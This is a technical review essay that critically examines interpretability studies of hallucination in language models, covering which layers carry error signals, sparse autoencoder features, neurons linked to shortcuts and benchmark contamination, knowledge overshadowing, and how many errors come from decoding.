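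General damage to the model could account for part of the apparent disagreement. The largest effect on accuracy, the collapse in correct titles, came from amplifying neurons fourfold and spread to every other field. No study found that suppression clearly improved factual accuracy over the unmodified model. The effect on compliance is harder to attribute to damage, because intervening on random neurons did not reproduce it in Nguyen's experiment. That control covers only one model, and a stricter version would use random neurons that write as much to the residual stream as the H-Neurons do.

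## Which layers carry the signal

*SPD-Faith Bench* locates abnormal neuron activity mainly in the middle and later layers of the network, but gives no layer number for the peak in its activation ratios. The claim is fairly weak, because those layers make up two thirds of the network and a layer chosen at random would usually satisfy it. Other studies do give layer numbers, so we can check the claim against them.

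### Neurons, directions and features

*Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (Pang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) looked for directions in the residual stream instead of measuring neurons. A direction is a fixed vector r, and the dot product r · x measures how strongly the stream x points along it.

Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each residual stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

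x ≈ f_1(x) d_1 + f_2(x) d_2 + … + b

Each direction d_i is called a feature, and f_i(x), which is never negative, is its activation. Training minimises this quantity, where x̂ is the sum on the right:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f_1(x) + f_2(x) + …)

The first part rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second is an L1 penalty that keeps most features at zero. The sum resembles the formula for a feed-forward layer's output, but neurons are part of the model, while features are a description that researchers fit afterwards, with a new dictionary for each layer.

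The table lists the layers that stood out in each study:

| Study | What it measured | Model | Layer / total | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vankadaru and colleagues | Neurons, one layer at a time | BioMistral-7B | 17 / 32 | 53% |
| | | Meditron-7B | 14 / 32 | 44% |
| | | PMC-LLaMA-7B | 10 / 32 | 31% |
| | | Llama-3.1-8B | 15 / 32 | 47% |
| Cavus and colleagues | Single neurons that recurred | Gemma-3-4B | 16, 26, 29 / 34 | 47%, 76%, 85% |
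| Huang and colleagues | Share of active neurons | Llama-3-8B | 20–29 / 32 | 63–91% |
| Suresh and colleagues | Autoencoder features | Gemma 2B-IT | 11 / 18 | 61% |
| Pang and colleagues | Residual stream directions | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 26, 30 / 36 | 72%, 83% |
| | | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21 / 28 | 75% |
| | | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 24, 27 / 36 | 67%, 75% |

(Pang and colleagues count layers from 0, so the table adds 1 to their numbers. If Vankadaru and colleagues or Cavus and colleagues also count from 0, their depths rise by about 3 percentage points.)

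The table is consistent with the claim about depth, since only PMC-LLaMA's best layer falls in the first third. But in several of these studies the other layers are not clearly worse than the best one, so the best layer's position is weak evidence.

### Neurons at different depths

Vankadaru and colleagues trained a probe on every layer and reported the one with the highest AUROC. They repeated this for two token positions and two measures of neuron activity, the gate value and the contribution score. The later position is called "Gen0", which the paper describes both as the last token of the prompt and as the first generated token. Each cell gives the best layer out of 32, followed by its AUROC:

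| Model | Prompt, gate value | Prompt, contribution | Gen0, gate value | Gen0, contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 24 (0.790) | 20 (0.789) | 17 (0.808) | 17 (0.807) |
| Meditron-7B | 18 (0.793) | 17 (0.796) | 14 (0.796) | 19 (0.791) |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 3 (0.768) | 2 (0.767) | 10 (0.767) | 8 (0.768) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 (0.843) | 28 (0.843) | 15 (0.863) | 15 (0.860) |

The best layer in PMC-LLaMA ranges from 2 to 10, but the AUROC changes by less than 0.002. The 95% confidence interval for each score is about 0.013 wide, so these results give no reason to prefer layer 10 to layer 2.

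The mixture of datasets probably explains why such shallow layers do so well. Recognising the dataset could account for almost all of PMC-LLaMA's score. This requires little more than recognising a few words, which a model can do in its first layers.

Llama-3.1-8B gives better evidence about depth, because recognising the dataset accounts for much less of its score. Its best layers are 15, 25 and 28. This fits the claim about middle and deep layers, but the change from 15 to 28 comes from measuring at a different token, so calling either one the single layer where this model represents its errors would be misleading.

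H-Neurons could provide another test, since the search for them covers every layer at once. But Gao and colleagues don't report in the main text which layers these neurons are in. Their contribution score would also complicate a comparison between layers, because it measures what each neuron writes relative to the output of its own layer. A neuron in layer 5 and one in layer 30 may both score 0.1 but write vectors of very different lengths.

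Cavus and colleagues name the layers of three neurons that recurred across their selections: neuron 4146 in layer 16, neuron 3593 in layer 26 and neuron 5754 in layer 29. Neuron 3593 appeared in Gemma on both TriviaQA and NQ-Open, and in MedGemma on BioASQ. Neuron 5754 recurred only between the two models.

None of the three neurons is in the first third of the model's layers, but three neurons placed at random would all fall outside that third about 30% of the time. The layer numbers are also partly arbitrary, because an L1 probe that selects a neuron in layer 16 might equally have selected a correlated one in layer 8.

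### Features that predict unfaithful summaries

Suresh and colleagues used Gemma 2B-IT, an 18-layer model, to summarise 1,006 articles. Another model scored each summary from 0 to 1 by how much of it the article did not support, so "hallucination" here means unsupported text, even if it is true.

For each article, the researchers recorded the highest activation of each of 16,384 features across the prompt. They then predicted the summary's score using partial least squares, a regression method that condenses the features into a few weighted sums, in this case four. Since the activations came from the prompt, the prediction didn't depend on anything the model had written.

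Features from layer 11 predicted the scores best. They explained 27% of the variation in scores for articles held out from training, and predicted with 73% accuracy whether a score would be above or below the median. Features from layer 18 did no better than chance. Suresh and colleagues conclude that the risk of hallucination arises mainly in intermediate layers, and that later layers play little part.

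That conclusion goes too far, because they tested only layers 1, 7, 11, 13 and 18. Layer 18 is the very last one, and layer 13 already belongs to the last third. Their results on other datasets also show much less difference between depths. These are the AUROCs for three of them: TriviaQA, CoQA (questions about a passage) and the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), scored with one correct answer:

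| Layer | TriviaQA | CoQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.663 | 0.529 | 0.611 |
| 7 | 0.656 | 0.526 | 0.589 |
| 11 | 0.708 | 0.539 | 0.611 |
| 13 | 0.701 | 0.539 | 0.607 |
| Last | 0.591 | 0.494 | 0.524 |

(The appendix calls the last layer 17, presumably because of a different numbering.)

Layer 11 is barely better than layer 13 on any of the datasets, and on TruthfulQA it only ties with layer 1. On TriviaQA, more than three quarters of layer 11's margin over guessing is already present at layer 1, when the model has hardly begun to process the question. Features at that depth probably reflect little more than which words the question contains. Some words evidently appear more often in harder questions, and a probe can use this without detecting any failure in the model.

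The drop at the last layer is more consistent, but it may be weak evidence about hallucination. At each token of the prompt, the last layer prepares a prediction of the next token, so it may discard information about the article that earlier layers still hold. The autoencoder could also be worse at the last layer. In the autoencoders that Suresh and colleagues trained themselves for Pythia-160M, a small text model with 12 layers, only 22% of the last layer's features were ever active, compared with at least 80% in every other layer.

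In another experiment on depth, Suresh and colleagues used these Pythia autoencoders to count the active features after shuffling the words of a text. In absolute terms, the average count rose most at layer 9, from 68 to 149. They describe this as a middle-layer effect, although layer 9 is three quarters of the way through the model. Relative to the normal count, the increase was largest at layer 11, from 32 to 86.

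One group of researchers suggests that a model facing confusing input activates concepts that have no basis in it, and that this leads to hallucination. They trained autoencoders on a vision model's responses to pure noise and found that many of the resulting features matched recognisable things in real photographs, such as dogs or bookshelves. This shows that the model's learned concepts influence its activations even when the input has no content. The evidence for a link to errors is weaker. In the vision model, the number of active features at layer 6 of 12 predicted mislabelled photographs with an AUROC of only 0.65, and the researchers didn't report the same test at other layers.

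Suresh and colleagues also tried to reduce hallucination by setting ten features in layer 11 to zero. Among the quarter of summaries with the highest hallucination scores, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.72. They had picked these summaries because their scores were high, so almost any change that made the model write a different summary would tend to lower the average. Setting ten random features in the same layer to zero would show how much of the fall comes from this selection.

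The way the ten features were chosen also makes the result harder to interpret. Features were ranked by importance to the prediction, using a formula that squares the weights, so a feature that predicts *faithful* summaries could rank as highly as one that predicts hallucination.

### Directions in multimodal models

Pang and colleagues studied whether multimodal models accept false descriptions of pictures. Each false description contained one wrong word, and five volunteers had 15 seconds each to find it. An error counted as obvious if at least four of them found it, and as elusive if at most two did or if three did and responses were slow. The models then judged whether each description matched its picture, answering "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

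In every layer, the researchers took the average residual stream for false descriptions and subtracted the average for accurate ones. They measured it after the question and before the answer, and calculated separate directions for obvious and elusive errors. They then removed part of the stream's component along a direction:

x' = x − α (r̂ · x) r̂

Here r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, and α sets how much to remove. They chose values between 0.7 and 0.9.

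Removing the direction for obvious errors lowered the probability of a wrong answer on obviously false descriptions by 8 to 35 percentage points in the three models. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, most of that probability moved to "uncertain" rather than "no". In LLaVA-OneVision, the probability of the right answer rose by 33 points on these descriptions and by 1 point on accurate ones, so the model had not simply become more inclined to say "no". These effects are much larger than those from suppressing neurons. Pang and colleagues don't report a comparison with random directions, which would make the effects more convincing.

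Removing directions taken from middle-to-late layers reduced errors most. But each direction was removed from the residual stream at every layer, so the experiment doesn't show that intervening in late layers works better than intervening in early ones.

Their selection rule also excluded the last 10% of layers, because changes there tend to have larger side effects. It excluded directions that altered the model's answers to accurate descriptions too much. These rules are sensible for a practical method, but they mean the chosen layers can't show where the signal is strongest.

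It is also unclear what the directions represent. They separate false descriptions from accurate ones regardless of the model's answer, so a direction could represent a mismatch the model has detected rather than a mistake it is about to make. In late layers, it might mostly reflect the answer the model is about to give, since the correct answer is "no" for every false description and "yes" for every accurate one. This would explain why the directions for obvious and elusive errors became more similar with depth.

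### Why later layers can look best

The residual stream carries information forward, so a probe can succeed at a layer that contributed nothing to the signal. If layer 8 writes something that predicts errors, the activations of neurons in layer 20 can reflect it too.

Choosing the layer with the highest score makes this worse. Suppose a probe's true AUROC rises from 0.65 at layer 1 to 0.80 at layer 12 of 32, then stays at 0.80 to the end. From layer 12 on, which layer has the highest measured score depends only on noise. If each of these layers is equally likely to score highest, the selected layer is on average layer 22, or 69% of the way through the model. A study would then report that the signal peaks in a deep layer, although it had reached full strength by layer 12.

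Many of the depths in the first table are near this value. They could reflect real peaks, but a plateau would produce similar numbers. Researchers could distinguish the two by publishing the score at every layer and identifying the earliest layer whose score is within the margin of error of the best. To find out what a layer adds, they could compare probes on the residual stream just before and just after it.

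The length of the residual stream can also distort comparisons, because it tends to grow as layers add to it. Suppose the average streams for right and wrong answers differ by a vector of length 1 at layer 5, where the stream has length 10, and by one of length 5 at layer 25, where it has length 50. The raw difference is five times as large at layer 25, but each layer normalises the stream before using it, so the difference is 10% of the input in both cases. Interventions of a fixed size bias the comparison towards earlier layers instead, since adding a vector of length 2 changes the stream by 20% at layer 5 but by only 4% at layer 25.

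This probably didn't produce the results above, because Vankadaru and colleagues rescaled each neuron's activations before training their probes, and Pang and colleagues removed a proportion of the stream's component rather than a fixed amount. It would matter more for a study that compared raw activation differences between layers.

### Where recall could fail

The depth of a signal would be more informative if a theory predicted where errors should arise. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Lei Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed a theory in which earlier feed-forward layers retrieve facts about the subject of a question, later attention layers select the fact that answers it, and an error can arise at either stage.

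The same false answer can come from errors at different depths. When a model is asked for Australia's capital, its earlier layers may never add "Canberra" to the residual stream, which leaves later attention with nothing correct to select. If they add both "Canberra" and "Sydney", attention may still select the wrong city. A study that averages over both kinds of error could find a broad signal with no clear peak, even if each kind had a definite location.

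We can't tell from existing depth profiles whether this account is right. The rise in Suresh and colleagues' TriviaQA scores between layers 7 and 11 might reflect retrieval, but it is only 0.05. Dai and colleagues found knowledge neurons mostly in the topmost layers, which fits poorly with early retrieval, though they studied an older kind of model. A better test would separate questions the model never answers correctly from those it sometimes answers correctly. The model must be able to retrieve the facts for the second group, so if the account is right, errors in that group should be harder to detect in early layers. Gao and colleagues filtered out the second group.

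*ReDeEP* (2024) offers a different explanation for models that answer from a supplied document. It proposes that late feed-forward layers add stored knowledge to the residual stream, which can override what attention has copied from the document. For example, the document may name a company's new chief executive while the model has stored the previous one's name. Attention copies the new name, a late feed-forward layer adds the old one, and the model answers with whichever ends up stronger. This explanation concerns statements the input doesn't support, so both it and the account of failed recall could be true.

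Huang and colleagues found more active neurons in layers 20–29 of 32, which fits this explanation. But their comparison doesn't isolate a conflict between the model's memory and a document, and a count of active neurons can't show whether those neurons' output favoured the remembered answer.

The failure of layer 18 to predict unfaithful summaries in Gemma 2B does not contradict *ReDeEP*, which concerns what late layers add while the model writes. Suresh and colleagues measured features while the model processed the article, and the same layer could contain no useful signal in the prompt and still introduce an unsupported name later. To test this, researchers would need to measure the feed-forward output at the token just before the unsupported name and check whether removing that output makes the model more likely to use the name given in the document.

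## Neurons associated with shortcuts

A shortcut often gives the right answer, so comparing right answers with wrong ones won't isolate the neurons responsible for it. Researchers can instead train one copy of a model to use the shortcut and another not to, then compare the copies. They can also calculate how much each neuron in a single model contributes to its answers, then remove the largest contributors to see whether accuracy improves.

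### Models that have seen the test

A model that trains on a benchmark's questions and answers can later score well on it from memory. In *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025) treat this problem, known as data contamination, as a source of shortcuts. They fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B-v0.2 on sets of 25,000 examples. The sets for the contaminated copies included 657 test questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, either in the original wording or as paraphrased by GPT-4. The sets for the clean copies included GSM8K's separate training questions or problems from the MATH benchmark, or contained only general instructions.

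To find neurons that contamination had changed, the researchers gave a contaminated and a clean model the same questions and recorded each neuron's activation a_i at the last token of the prompt. The comparative score is the root mean square difference:

S_i = √(average of (a_i,contaminated − a_i,clean)²)

A neuron can differ between two models without affecting their answers, so Zhu and colleagues also used a causal score based on patching. To patch a neuron, they ran the original base model on the same text, recorded the neuron's activation there, and substituted it for the activation in the fine-tuned model. They repeated this for every generated token. The causal score rewards neurons whose patching hurts the contaminated model and spares the clean one:

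C = 1 + (fall in contaminated accuracy) − (fall in clean accuracy)

If patching lowers the contaminated model's accuracy from 80% to 50% and the clean model's from 35% to 33%, the score is 1 + 0.30 − 0.02 = 1.28.

Testing neurons one at a time would take too long, so the researchers patched blocks of 512 adjacent neurons. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so the neurons in a block may be unrelated, and a few of them could account for its high score. The paper doesn't explain how it combines the two scores into one ranking.

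Patching the top 5,000 neurons brought a contaminated model down to about the level of a clean one, while patching 20,000 harmed both. Zhu and colleagues therefore chose 5,000, which is 1.4% of the neurons in Llama-2-7B and 1.1% of those in Mistral-7B. They don't say which layers these neurons are in, so the study can't be used to test the claim about middle and deep layers.

The table gives accuracy on the 657 GSM8K questions, in percent, before and after patching:

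| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 18.5 | 40.0 |
| Test questions, once | 40.5 → 27.0 | 58.5 → 42.0 |
| Test questions, five times | 80.0 → 30.2 | 88.7 → 45.6 |
| Paraphrased test questions, once | 33.4 → 20.5 | 48.6 → 41.5 |
| Paraphrased test questions, five times | 46.5 → 26.8 | 56.1 → 43.3 |
| GSM8K training questions | 35.0 → 28.5 | 49.6 → 45.3 |
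| MATH problems | 19.5 → 19.0 | 39.5 → 38.2 |
| General instructions only | 20.2 → 21.5 | 42.5 → 43.0 |

Some of this fall would occur whatever the neurons' role, because patching in activations from the base model partly reverses fine-tuning, and the contaminated models had gained the most from fine-tuning. But patching also removed a larger share of the contaminated models' gains over the base model (61% to 89%) than of the gains made by the two models trained on GSM8K's training questions (39% and 45%).

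Zhu and colleagues attribute the second loss to the removal of another shortcut, familiarity with the benchmark's format. A loss of skill could explain it equally well. On a separate set of maths problems, the Mistral model trained on these questions scored 42.8%, compared with 31.8% for the base model. That gain is larger than its gain on GSM8K, so at least part of what it learned was useful beyond that benchmark.

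Patching the neurons also worked on other benchmarks, which is better evidence that they have a general role. In a Llama-2 model contaminated with MAWPS, another set of maths problems, patching the neurons found with GSM8K lowered the MAWPS score from 83.2% to 38.5%. Clean models' scores changed by at most 1.6 points. Patching also had little effect on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changing scores by no more than 1.7 points. However, other model families needed their own sets of neurons.

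Zhu and colleagues also applied the method to 19 publicly available models and compared the patched GSM8K scores with scores on the maths part of MixEval, a benchmark they trust more. They report a Spearman correlation above 0.95, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. But the correlation calculated from the published scores was already 0.92 before patching, and rose to 0.97 after. The whole increase comes from one model with a badly inflated GSM8K score, which patching lowered from 45.2% to 21.7%. The model scored only 15.5% on MixEval. Without it, the correlation is 0.96 both before and after patching, so patching didn't make the ranking of the other 18 models more accurate.

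### Attributing an answer to neurons

In *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that some neurons push a model strongly towards an answer by using correlations that held in its training data but mislead it on the current task. Instead of starting from a known shortcut, they looked for neurons with a large influence on the answer, tested removing them, and kept the removals that improved accuracy.

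They measured influence with integrated gradients. A gradient shows how much an output would change if one changed a weight very slightly. It can be close to zero even for an important neuron, if the neuron has already had its full effect. Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient while the weight grows from zero to its actual value. For neuron j with gate weight w_j:

IG_j = w_j × ∫₀¹ M′(αw_j) dα

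M is the highest score that the model gives to any next token, M′ is its gradient with respect to the neuron's weight, and α runs from 0 to 1. (A real neuron has thousands of gate weights, but the paper writes them as one.)

Suppose M = 6w − w², where w is the neuron's weight, and the actual weight is 3. The gradient, 6 − 2w, is zero there, so the neuron would seem unimportant if judged by its ordinary gradient. But the gradient averages 3 between w = 0 and w = 3, so IG = 3 × 3 = 9, which is exactly how much M would fall if one removed the neuron.

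The match is expected, because the formula always gives the effect of removing a neuron when only that neuron's weight varies. But Ali and colleagues report scoring all 352,256 neurons in Llama-2-7B in 4.4 seconds per question. That is too fast to treat each neuron separately, so they presumably scaled many at once. Each neuron's score would then be its share of a joint effect, which could differ from the effect of removing that neuron alone.

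The method averages the neuron scores over ten questions from a task. It then removes the top 5%, 10% and so on up to 40% of neurons from one layer at a time, and keeps the layer and percentage with the highest accuracy. The pseudocode in the paper goes up to 50%. In a model with 32 layers, this means comparing 256 pruned versions on ten questions. Computing the neuron scores doesn't require labels, but choosing a version by its accuracy does, although Ali and colleagues describe the method as needing none.

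They tested the pruned models on natural language inference (NLI), MMLU, the sentiment of film reviews with two or five categories (SST2 and SST5), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), and choosing a likely cause or effect (COPA). The gains in percentage points were:

| Model | NLI | MMLU | SST2 | SST5 | BoolQ | COPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | n/a | 7.6 | 3.6 |
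| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

Accuracy improved in all 23 cases on test questions that the method had not used. Repeating the search on BoolQ with five different random samples of ten questions gave almost the same accuracy each time. The gains came from removing many neurons. For Llama-3.1-8B on BoolQ, removing 35% of the neurons in one layer, or about 5,000, worked best.

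The control is less convincing. Removing random neurons changed accuracy by at most 0.04 points in the three newer models, and often didn't change it. Removing a third of a layer would be unlikely to leave so many scores unchanged to two decimal places. The paper doesn't report how many random neurons it removed or whether it also searched all layers and percentages for the random sets. A fair control would choose the best of 256 random prunings in the same way.

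Another result raises doubts about how the search works. Ali and colleagues ran it on ten BoolQ questions that Llama-3.1 already answered correctly. No pruned version could beat the original model on these questions, so accuracy couldn't show which prunings helped. Yet test accuracy rose to 85.3%, higher than with randomly chosen questions. Either the choice among tied versions was lucky, or the search also used other questions. The paper refers in one place to a held-out validation set and elsewhere to the same ten questions.

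For Llama-2 on SST2, the search selected layer 10 of 32. This layer is in the first third of the network, so neurons whose removal helps need not be in the middle or deep layers.

### Removing a shortcut or adapting to the test

Better scores don't show that Ali and colleagues removed a shortcut. Their ten questions came from the same dataset as the test questions and used the same prompt, so the search could equally have found neurons that interfere with a particular style of question.

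Pruning could plausibly raise the BoolQ score just by making "yes" less likely, because of how the prompt is worded. The prompt reads, "Is the answer to the question encapsulated in the passage?" The passages normally contain the answer, so a model that follows the wording literally should say "yes" even when the right answer is "no". Both Llama models gained more on BoolQ than on any other task. Measuring accuracy separately on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no" would show whether this was the reason.

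Testing for a shortcut requires questions on which it gives the wrong answer. In natural language inference, for example, one could collect pairs of sentences where "never" appears but there is no contradiction. If pruning removed a rule linking "never" to contradiction, accuracy should rise on these pairs and might fall slightly on pairs where the rule gives the right answer. An equal rise on both would suggest that the model had adapted better to the task in general. Zhu and colleagues come closer to such a test, since they know which models saw the answers, but memorising answers is an extreme kind of shortcut, and the neurons they identify may be unrelated to words like "never".

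The activity of neurons behind a shortcut should also explain why the shortcut depends on a prompt's wording. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), Zhang, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o how likely a dead cat in Schrödinger's box was to be alive when someone opened it. The model correctly answered 0%. When they described the box's contents at greater length, listing the dead cat first, it answered 50%, the usual answer for a living cat. Suppressing the neurons responsible should restore the model's answer of 0% without changing its answer to the ordinary puzzle.

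### When a frequent association displaces a fact

GPT-4o's mistake about the cat is also a hallucination, since the answer is false. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of error knowledge overshadowing, in which a frequent pattern in the training data hides a less frequent one that shares most of its words. When they asked a model for a famous singer in North Korea, it named Kim Jong Un, as if the question had not included the word "singer".

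To study the effect under controlled conditions, they trained models on artificial sequences of tokens in which one pattern occurred P times as often as its rival, with P between 2 and 100. They measured how often a model gave the frequent answer to the rare prompt, and divided this by how often it gave the frequent answer where it was correct. If the rates are 30% and 90%, the relative hallucination rate R is 0.33. They found that R grew with the logarithm of P:

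R = α log(P / P_c)

Here α and P_c are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of P therefore adds the same amount to R. The rate also rose with model size and with the number of words the two patterns shared. None of the training data was false, so inaccurate sources can't explain these errors.

The effect may depend on when training stops. In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025), Huang, Yan and colleagues tracked models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through training on similar artificial data. Overshadowing rose to nearly 100% and then fell as the models learned the rarer patterns. Larger models showed the effect earlier but recovered faster, which complicates the finding that larger models overshadow more. The paper's analysis of the mechanism focuses on attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, so it doesn't identify feed-forward neurons.

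Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, offer a more general account. They propose that a few words of a prompt, not necessarily next to one another, can trigger a false answer that often accompanies them. They measure the strength of the link between a set of input words s and an output o as:

Ψ(o, s) = log [P(o appears, given s) / P(o appears)]

If a model names Elton John in 1% of all its answers but in 20% of its answers to prompts containing "Lion King", Ψ is log 20, or about 3. In one example, adding the sentence "he never watched the Lion King" to a description of a singer makes the model more likely to name Elton John, who wrote songs for the film, even though the sentence gives no reason to think of him. On this account, a hallucination occurs when the associations with a false answer are stronger in total than those with the correct one.

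Sun and colleagues looked for such triggers by keeping some of a prompt's words, replacing the rest in several ways and checking whether the same false output came back. When they kept half the prompt, the words their method chose reproduced the false output 46.5% of the time in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 19.8% for the best of the other methods that finished. In Olmo-7B, whose training data is public, they also counted how often each false output appeared in documents containing its trigger. This frequency correlated with how reliably the trigger produced the output, with a coefficient of 0.72.

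This is good evidence that some hallucinations fit the definition of a shortcut. Answering with whatever usually accompanies the words in a question often works but fails in exceptional cases. However, the evidence concerns only inputs and outputs. Sun and colleagues prove that a Transformer could represent associations of this kind, but they don't show which neurons in a trained model do so.

### Shortcuts that look like recall

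If such a hallucination comes from the same process as a correct answer, the neurons' activity may look mostly normal. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested whether detectors can recognise these errors. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth city, a university and four other attributes. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. They trained small language models on half of these people and used others to test detection.

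Some detectors worked well at ρ = 0, but most did poorly at ρ = 0.9, including linear probes on the model's internal activations. This makes sense, because at ρ = 0.9 guessing from the surname is right about nine times in ten, even for a person the model has never encountered. The model has learned a good rule, and its activations may not differ much when it applies that rule to an exception.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, looked for the same distinction in ordinary factual errors. A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is using a real association between Obama and the city, while a model that invents a birthplace for an obscure person may have no association to use. To separate the two kinds of error, they blocked attention from the name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the predicted next token changed. They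 called an error associated if blocking attention changed the prediction more than it did on average for correct answers, and unassociated if it did not.

Of 8,787 errors by Llama-3-8B, 16% were associated. The researchers then trained probes to distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs:

| What the detector used | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
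| Hidden state at the person or thing named | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Wikipedia page views (bottom row), which contain no information from inside the model, are almost as good as the probes at finding unassociated errors. The probes may therefore mostly detect unfamiliar subjects. On associated errors, page views are useless and the probes lose most of their accuracy, though an AUROC of 0.69 is still better than chance.

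This result is partly due to how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They defined associated errors as those that depend strongly on the name, as correct answers also do, so the definition itself accounts for some of the similarity in attention patterns. They also changed the model's internal states directly at the name and at the last token. These interventions had similar effects on correct answers and associated errors, which the sorting method explains less easily. They conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the answer is true.

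The hallucinations that most resemble shortcuts also have the internal states most similar to those of correct answers, which counts against a simple version of the claim in *SPD-Faith Bench*. Hallucinations have more clearly distinctive activity when the model has no strong association to rely on.

### Overlap between the two sets of neurons

This also makes it hard to predict whether H-Neurons, the neurons selected because they predict hallucination, include the neurons behind shortcuts. If most of the errors used to find H-Neurons were unassociated, the probe may have selected neurons that respond to unfamiliar subjects, which could be quite separate from neurons that store frequent associations. However, Gao and colleagues found that H-Neurons affect compliance with misleading prompts, so some neurons could still play a role in both hallucination and shortcuts.

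None of these studies measures how many neurons the two sets have in common. Cheang and colleagues come closest, but they compare hidden states rather than sets of neurons. The shortcut study by Ali and colleagues and the H-Neurons study by Gao and colleagues would be a natural place to start, since both used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3.

The number of neurons shared by the H-Neurons and the pruned set would need to be compared with the number expected by chance. Gao and colleagues selected about 160 H-Neurons in Mistral-7B-v0.3. If the pruning method removed 35% of the neurons in one layer, or 1.1% of all the model's neurons, the two sets would share about two neurons by chance. Both methods may also favour neurons with large contributions, which would increase the overlap even if the neurons had different roles, so the random sets used for comparison should be matched for contribution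 size.

A small overlap would be equally hard to interpret, because an L1 probe can give weight to one neuron and none to another that carries the same signal. Interventions would be more informative. One could fine-tune two copies of the same model on Wang and colleagues' invented people, using surnames that predict birthplaces for one copy but not the other, and use patching to find the neurons responsible for the difference. Suppressing those neurons should reduce false answers based on surnames without affecting recall of memorised birthplaces. Suppressing H-Neurons in the same model would show whether they affect the same errors.

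## Altered computation or decoding error

Lv and colleagues infer from unusual neuron activity that hallucinations may come from changes in a model's computation, not only from decoding errors. Checking this requires tracing a wrong answer back to where the error began.

### Three ways to answer "Sydney"

Suppose someone asks a 32-layer model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Sydney". The invented probabilities below show three ways this could happen:

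| What went wrong | Canberra / Sydney after layer 20 | Canberra / Sydney at the output |
|---|---|---|
| Unlucky draw | 50% / 20% | 60% / 30% |
| Right answer overridden | 50% / 20% | 25% / 65% |
| Right answer never retrieved | 1% / 15% | 2% / 55% |

In the first row, the model favours Canberra throughout and sampling happens to pick Sydney. This is the only pure decoding error of the three, since another draw from the same probabilities would probably have been right. In the second row, later layers reverse a preference that the middle layers had right. In the third, Canberra never gets more than a tiny probability. (The last two resemble the failures of selection and retrieval in Lei Yu and colleagues' account.)

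Greedy decoding returns "Canberra" in the first row and "Sydney" in the other two, so it identifies the unlucky draw. Repeated sampling estimates the output probabilities. In 30 samples, "Canberra" would appear about 18 times in the first row, seven or eight times in the second, and rarely more than once in the third.

Greedy decoding can fail to reveal a decoding error because it picks one token at a time, not a whole answer. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and begins its answer with "Sydney" 45% of the time, "Canberra" 30%, and "The capital is Canberra" 25%. Greedy decoding returns "Sydney", although 55% of samples would be right. Sampling many answers and taking the most frequent one would correct this, if both Canberra phrasings are counted as the same answer.

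Neither method looks inside the model, so neither can show whether the right answer was ever ahead in an earlier layer. The logit lens can. At the output, a model normalises the residual stream, multiplies it by a matrix W_U to get a score for every token, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The logit lens applies the same steps to the stream x_l after an earlier layer l:

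p_l = softmax(W_U · norm(x_l))

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix W_U to an intermediate layer's hidden state, which gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. An early layer may hold the answer in a form that W_U can't decode, so a low probability doesn't prove that the answer is absent. The tuned lens is meant to correct for this by training a separate transformation for each layer.

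### How many errors come from decoding

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, published figures that give a rough idea of how common unlucky draws are. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question from four models. The table compares the accuracy of one random sample, greedy decoding and the most frequent of the 30 answers:

| Model | One sample | Greedy | Most frequent |
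|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b | 54% | 63% | 65% |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 64% | 63% | 67% |
| Llama3-8b | 58% | 66% | 68% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 67% | 69% | 71% |

Greedy decoding reduces errors by about a fifth in the two base models but makes little difference in the instruction-tuned models. Even the most frequent answer is wrong on 29% to 35% of questions, so random sampling does not explain most errors on TriviaQA.

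Decoding matters more in tasks with longer answers. Mistral-7b solved 25% of a set of maths problems with greedy decoding and 49% when its most frequent answer was used. Changing only the decoding method therefore removed nearly a third of the greedy errors.

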